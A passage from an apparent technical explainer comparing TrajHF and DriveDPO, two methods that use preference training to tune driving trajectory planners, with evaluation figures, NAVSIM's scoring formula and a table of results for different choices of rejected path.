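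Five professional annotators compared the trained planners with the original on 199 clips where the original had clearly missed the desired style. They judged TrajHF's path at least as good as the original's in 75 per cent of cases, and the path from supervised fine-tuning at least as good in 65 per cent. These figures include ties, so they overstate how often annotators preferred the new path. On ordinary driving, TrajHF had a lower average displacement error than the original planner, while supervised fine-tuning had a higher one.

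Li, Ren and colleagues rejected displacement error as a test of style because it doesn't reliably show whether a car overtakes, yet they built their reward from displacement. The reward may work because all eight paths start from the same scene, and those that overtake usually end closer to a recording in which the driver overtook. On the aggressive clips, training with this reward lowered the planner's diversity score from 0.36 to 0.26, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.39.

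TrajHF's headline score of 93.95 on NAVSIM, a benchmark of planned paths, is weak evidence about the effect of the preference stage. The score comes from the diffusion planner trained without the company's own driving data, and a filter selected from 100 candidate paths.

### Rejecting paths that look human but are unsafe

A planned path can be close to a human drive and still be unsafe. If a driver brakes hard behind another car, a path that stops two metres beyond where the driver did may cause a crash, while one that stops two metres short is probably safe. A squared-error loss penalises both equally. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a simulator to score safety.

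Their planner chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 four-second paths, which summarise the variety of human drives. It gives every path a probability, so DPO needs no sum over steps. The NAVSIM simulator scores a path by

$$\text{score} = \text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \frac{5 \times \text{progress} + 5 \times \text{time to collision} + 2 \times \text{comfort}}{12}$$

where each part lies between 0 and 1. A path with a progress score of 0.8 and full marks elsewhere scores 0.92. If it leaves the road, the score drops to 0, however comfortable the ride.

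Before preference training, the planner learns a target distribution that combines this score with similarity to the human path. It then samples 1,024 paths for each scene, and the one with the highest combined score serves as the preferred example. Shang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the rejected path. "Unsafe" means a simulator score below 0.3. The table gives the average simulator score on a scale of 0 to 100.

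| Rejected path | Score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 88.8 |
| Lowest combined score | 89.3 |
| Unsafe path closest to the preferred one | 89.7 |
| Unsafe path closest to the human one | 90.0 |

The planner learns little from an easy comparison with the worst path. An unsafe path that resembles human driving is more useful because it teaches the planner that similarity doesn't guarantee safety. TrajHF would give such a path a high reward, while DriveDPO uses it as the rejected example.

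Most of DriveDPO's improvement came before the preference stage. A version trained only on human paths scored 82.5, and adding the simulator score to its training target raised this to 88.8. Preference training, which combined DPO with the earlier loss, added the last 1.2 points. The recorded human drives score 94.8.

Shang and colleagues use the same simulator score to label the training data and to test the planner, and they acknowledge that its fixed rules cannot capture every risk. Other road users in NAVSIM also don't react to the planned path. In Bench2Drive, a simulation where the planner's actions affect what happens next, their planner completed 30.6 per cent of routes without a violation, against 30.0 per cent for the best of the four earlier methods they compared. Its comfort score was 26.8, against 46.0 for another method. They give no Bench2Drive result for the planner without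 DPO, so the effect of preference training on interactive driving is unmeasured.
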